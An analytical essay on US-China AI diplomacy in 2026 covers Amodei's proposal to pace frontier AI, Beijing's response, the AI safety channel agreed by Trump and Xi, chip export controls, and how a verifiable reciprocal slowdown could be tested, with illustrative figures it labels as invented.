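The debate of September 2026 began with a private citizen's essay, Amodei's *We Must Pace the Frontier*, which proposed three steps. First, every leading AI company would let outside evaluators work inside it with nearly as much access as employees have. Companies in democracies would then agree on safety standards and limits on the pace of progress, with help from their governments. Finally, the United States and other democracies would try to coordinate with authoritarian governments, as far as they could check compliance.

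Amodei meant his plan to slow AI "without sacrificing commercial advantage or the United States' lead". He wanted Washington to keep its curbs on chips and chipmaking equipment and to crack down on smuggling and on remote access to data centres, according to Stan (2026), in *Beijing calls Amodei’s AI slowdown plan a Cold War script*. Sputnik's *Anthropic CEO’s China AI Curbs Draw Criticism as ‘Hostile’ and ‘Groundless’* (2026), a Russian state outlet's version of a Global Times article, quotes him as expecting the measures to "widen America's lead significantly over the next 3-5 years".

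Two days later a reporter asked the Chinese foreign ministry about the essay. Its spokesman, Guo Jiakun, said that "fear-mongering, confrontation and vicious competition" would only hamper the global governance of AI, according to Xinhua's *Fear-mongering will only hamper efforts toward sound global AI governance* (2026). In the words Xinhua quotes, Guo neither offered to slow down nor refused to, though many accounts treat his answer as a refusal. The *Wall Street Journal* article in Mint says that he described American calls for a slowdown as fearmongering and part of a Cold War playbook. But KPBS's *Beijing hits back at Anthropic CEO's call to curb China's AI development* (2026), a report from the American broadcaster NPR, presents his remarks as a response to Amodei's warnings about China. It attributes the phrase "Cold War playbook" to a Global Times editorial, and the phrase does not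 appear in Xinhua's short report.

The state-run *China Daily* called Anthropic's proposal an attempt "to blunt China's AI advance" and compared it to a club that writes its rules before announcing the guest list, according to Tom's Hardware's *Chinese state media counters Anthropic's call to put brakes on AI development*. But it supported the planned safety dialogue with Washington and said the two countries should cooperate on dangers that neither can manage alone. Xiang Ligang, a Chinese technology commentator quoted by Sputnik, said Amodei was contradicting himself by wanting to work with China on the pace of AI development while holding it back.

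Amodei was also in no position to make an offer, because the US government would not have slowed down even if Beijing had agreed to. On the day Guo spoke, Trump called the campaign against AI a "SICK conspiracy" and said the United States would go on leading China.

### Why this says little about reciprocity

Even with Trump's support, the plan would have been a poor way to find out whether China returns restraint. A simple calculation shows why. Suppose that American and Chinese models both improve by 12 points a year on some test, and that the Americans start 6 points ahead. All of these figures are invented:

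| Case | American gain per year | Chinese gain per year | American lead after three years |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nobody slows down | 12 | 12 | 6 |
| Only the United States slows down | 9 | 12 | −3 |
| The United States slows down and tighter controls slow China more | 9 | 6 | 15 |
| Both slow down equally | 9 | 9 | 6 |

The second case explains why Amodei wants to keep the controls. Without them, an American slowdown could put China in front. But to Beijing, his proposal looked like the third case, in which both countries slow down and China ends up much further behind than if nobody had done anything. A Chinese government that mainly wanted security would reject that, and so would one that wanted to dominate, so Americans couldn't tell from a refusal which one they face.

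An equal slowdown would be a better but imperfect test, because it would keep China in second place and Chinese leaders would have to trust the Americans not to use their lead against them.

A defender of Amodei's approach could reply that pressure and negotiation have worked together before. In 1979 NATO announced that it would put new nuclear missiles in Western Europe and offered the Soviet Union talks on limiting such weapons. The Soviet negotiators walked out in 1983, when the missiles began to arrive, but later returned, and in 1987 the two superpowers agreed to destroy all their missiles of this kind. However, NATO was willing to give up its missiles as part of the bargain. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (November 2026), Amodei described his third step as coordinating with China on safety "while also holding the line on export controls". China would have to accept limits on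 its AI while the United States continued to withhold chips.

### Talks from Geneva to Shenzhen

The American and Chinese governments held their first talks devoted to AI in Geneva on 14 May 2024, six months after Biden and Xi agreed to hold them. The American officials wanted to discuss the technology's risks and complained about Chinese misuse of AI. The Chinese delegation, led by a foreign ministry official responsible for North America, complained about American restrictions. On the same day, the Biden administration announced higher tariffs on Chinese chips and electric cars. The two sides issued no joint statement and never held a second round, though that November their leaders agreed that humans should keep control over the use of nuclear weapons.

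Talks resumed under Trump. Xi visited Washington in September 2026 and, according to the Chinese account, told Trump that the two countries could continue their AI dialogue and jointly prevent misuse of AI (Stan, *‘Always under human control’*, 2026). They also agreed to set up a channel for AI safety. According to the White House, the leaders had agreed to say "super intelligence" instead of "artificial intelligence" (CBS News, *Trump and Xi agree to set up AI safety channel*, 2026). Analysts quoted in The News International thought the channel might matter more than the visit's trade deals (*Was AI the real breakthrough at Xi-Trump summit?*, 2026).

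Bessent described the plans in a speech on 10 November. According to Head Topics' *Scott Bessent Previews US-China AI Dialogue Ahead of Shenzhen Talks* (2026), he said the two governments expected to share methods for testing advanced models before release and for keeping people in charge of them, and had agreed to establish a channel for alerting each other directly to serious AI incidents. The Straits Times' *Trump, Xi signal closeness in Shenzhen even as trade, tech disputes linger* reports only that they had agreed in principle to explore such a channel, and that its scope was still unclear.

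Six days after the speech, Washington restricted Chinese companies' remote access to American chips. China's commerce ministry said the rule departed from the consensus between the two leaders, according to Global Times. The foreign ministry called the rule "economic coercion," as reported in Global Times' *Chinese FM slams new US rule curbing China’s access to AI chips*. Both ministries threatened a response.

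Xi nevertheless met Trump in Shenzhen on 19 November, during a summit of Asia-Pacific leaders, and said that the two countries should coordinate against AI safety risks and keep AI under human control at all times. The Chinese account of the meeting did not mention the chip rule. Trump told the summit that the United States opposed "any form of globalist regulation", but also that people had to be careful with the technology, according to VOA's *US, China leaders agree on human control of military SI*. Afterwards he told NBC that he and Xi thought some guardrails would be good, at least at a minimal level. When a reporter asked what "minimal" meant, he said that they had not discussed definitions (B.T.'s *Trump* (2026), a Danish report that draws on Reuters).

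The next day Bessent announced that the two presidents had agreed that humans must always take part in military decisions. That would go well beyond the 2024 statement on nuclear weapons. But according to Centrum.cz's *O životě a smrti nesmí rozhodovat algoritmus*, a Czech report, VOA did not find the agreement in any of the written statements, and the Chinese foreign ministry's account mentioned no limits on military systems. Bessent also said the understanding would not stop either country from seeking a technological advantage.

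Trump and Xi are due to meet again at the G20 summit in Miami on 14 and 15 December. Trump says Xi will attend, according to the Russian report *Трамп заявил, что Си Цзиньпин посетит саммит G20 в Майами* (AiF, 2026). Sun Chenghao, a researcher at Tsinghua University, told The Straits Times that a key measure of success would be whether earlier agreements turned into working arrangements. A published procedure for the incident channel, or a first alert that reached the other side, would be stronger evidence than another warm meeting.

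China's willingness to talk fits the spiral model slightly better than the deterrence model, because a state that mainly fears accidents and American intentions has good reason to want a channel for talks. But Beijing gives up almost nothing by talking, and doing so helps Xi present China as the responsible power, especially when Trump is attacking global regulation in the same city.

China's mild reaction to the remote-access rule is harder to explain with the spiral model. In December 2024 China banned exports of three minerals to the United States the day after new chip controls, but in November 2026 it made threats and went ahead with the summit. A supporter of the deterrence model could say that firmness worked, but Xi had other reasons to avoid a quarrel. He was hosting the summit, and the trade truce was due to expire on 10 January. Foreign data centres also had 90 days to apply for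 licences, which gave Beijing time to see how strictly Washington would enforce the rule.

### Washington never stopped seeking a lead

Each time the United States eased one restriction, it kept or added others:

| Date | What Washington eased | What it kept or added |
|---|---|---|
| July–August 2025 | Sales of the H20 | A ban on better chips; the "Winning the Race" action plan |
| November 2025 | The rule extending the Entity List to subsidiaries, for one year | All earlier listings |
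| December 2025 | Sales of the H200 | A ban on Nvidia's newest chips |
| September 2026 | Relations, through the AI dialogue and incident channel | The chip controls; Trump's promise to stay ahead |
| November 2026 | Little beyond general support for guardrails | Limits on remote access to chips |

Members of Congress were also unwilling to give up the lead. John Moolenaar, who chairs the House committee on China, said the November rule would "help protect America's lead in the AI race" (Select Committee on the CCP's *Commerce Rule Closes Loophole China Was Exploiting* (2026)).

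U in the earlier equation fell slightly at times but never came close to zero. The claim that China kept racing after the United States relaxed its controls is based on a small and temporary change within a policy of keeping China behind, and nobody has yet seen what China would do if that policy ended.

The second row is the best evidence that China can reciprocate a concession. Beijing suspended its new controls on rare earths when Washington suspended the subsidiaries rule. Both governments knew what they were getting, and either could quickly tell if the other broke the deal. But they were suspending measures they had introduced only weeks before, and neither had to slow its AI development. A supporter of the deterrence model would add that Washington retreated because China threatened to withhold rare earths.

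### What a fair test would need

In a better test, the US government would offer China something it wanted in return for something Americans could observe. For example, Washington might license a fixed number of advanced chips for data centres that accepted inspectors, and limit the largest American training runs if China limited its own. A test that required China to accept limits while the chip controls stayed in place would have the same fault as Amodei's plan.

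Both sides would need ways to check compliance. Inspectors could count the chips in a large data centre, measure its electricity use and examine records of how the chips had been used. They would find it harder to detect smuggled chips, a training run split between several sites, or a new method that needed less compute. Chinese inspectors would need comparable access to American laboratories. The embedded evaluators that Amodei proposes would not reassure Beijing unless it trusted whoever employed them.

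Amodo's *AI Verification is needed for the US & China* argues that suitable technology would let the two countries slow down without trusting each other, as it did in nuclear arms control. Under the 1987 missile treaty, American inspectors watched the gates of a Soviet factory and Soviet inspectors watched one in Utah. However, a forbidden training run is harder to recognise than a missile. IFP, a Washington think tank, recommends that the United States use its dialogue with China to draft joint guidelines on rapid AI progress and prepare ways to verify compliance. That work could begin before either country agreed to limits.

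The offer would also have to last, since China will not cancel a chip factory because of a licence that Washington might withdraw in three months. American policy on chips has changed for reasons that have little to do with Chinese conduct. According to VOA's *US moves to restrict China's remote access to advanced SI chips*, Rush Doshi, who worked on China in the Biden White House, attributes the remote-access rule to a scandal involving Huang, who resigned from Nvidia shortly before it. Beijing would therefore put little trust in a promise that depended only on the president. Legislation would be more credible, but Congress has mostly pressed for tighter controls. Americans would have similar doubts about Chinese promises, since no Chinese court or parliament could hold Xi to them.

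A large offer would be dangerous if the deterrence model were right, so Washington could begin with small ones. In 1962 the psychologist Charles Osgood proposed a method in which one side announces a limited concession, carries it out, invites the other to respond, and goes further only if it does. In a speech in June 1963, President Kennedy said the United States would not resume nuclear tests in the atmosphere as long as other countries also held back. Within two months the United States, the Soviet Union and Britain signed a treaty banning such tests. They had been negotiating for years, so the speech was only one cause.

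Detecting cheating quickly would preserve part of the American lead. If American laboratories stopped completely while Chinese ones secretly continued, the lead would shrink by about a month for each month of cheating. Epoch AI estimated that the best open models, most of them Chinese, lagged by about four months. If the American lead is roughly that size, inspections that caught cheating within two months would leave the United States about two months ahead.

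Both governments' analysts should write down their forecasts before the offer, so that nobody can explain away the result. Supporters of the spiral model should expect China to admit inspectors after some hesitation and to keep its largest training runs within the agreed limit. Supporters of the deterrence model should expect China to take the chips, argue about access and keep training. China would probably go on building chip factories either way, for reasons that go back at least to 2006, so new factories should not count as cheating.
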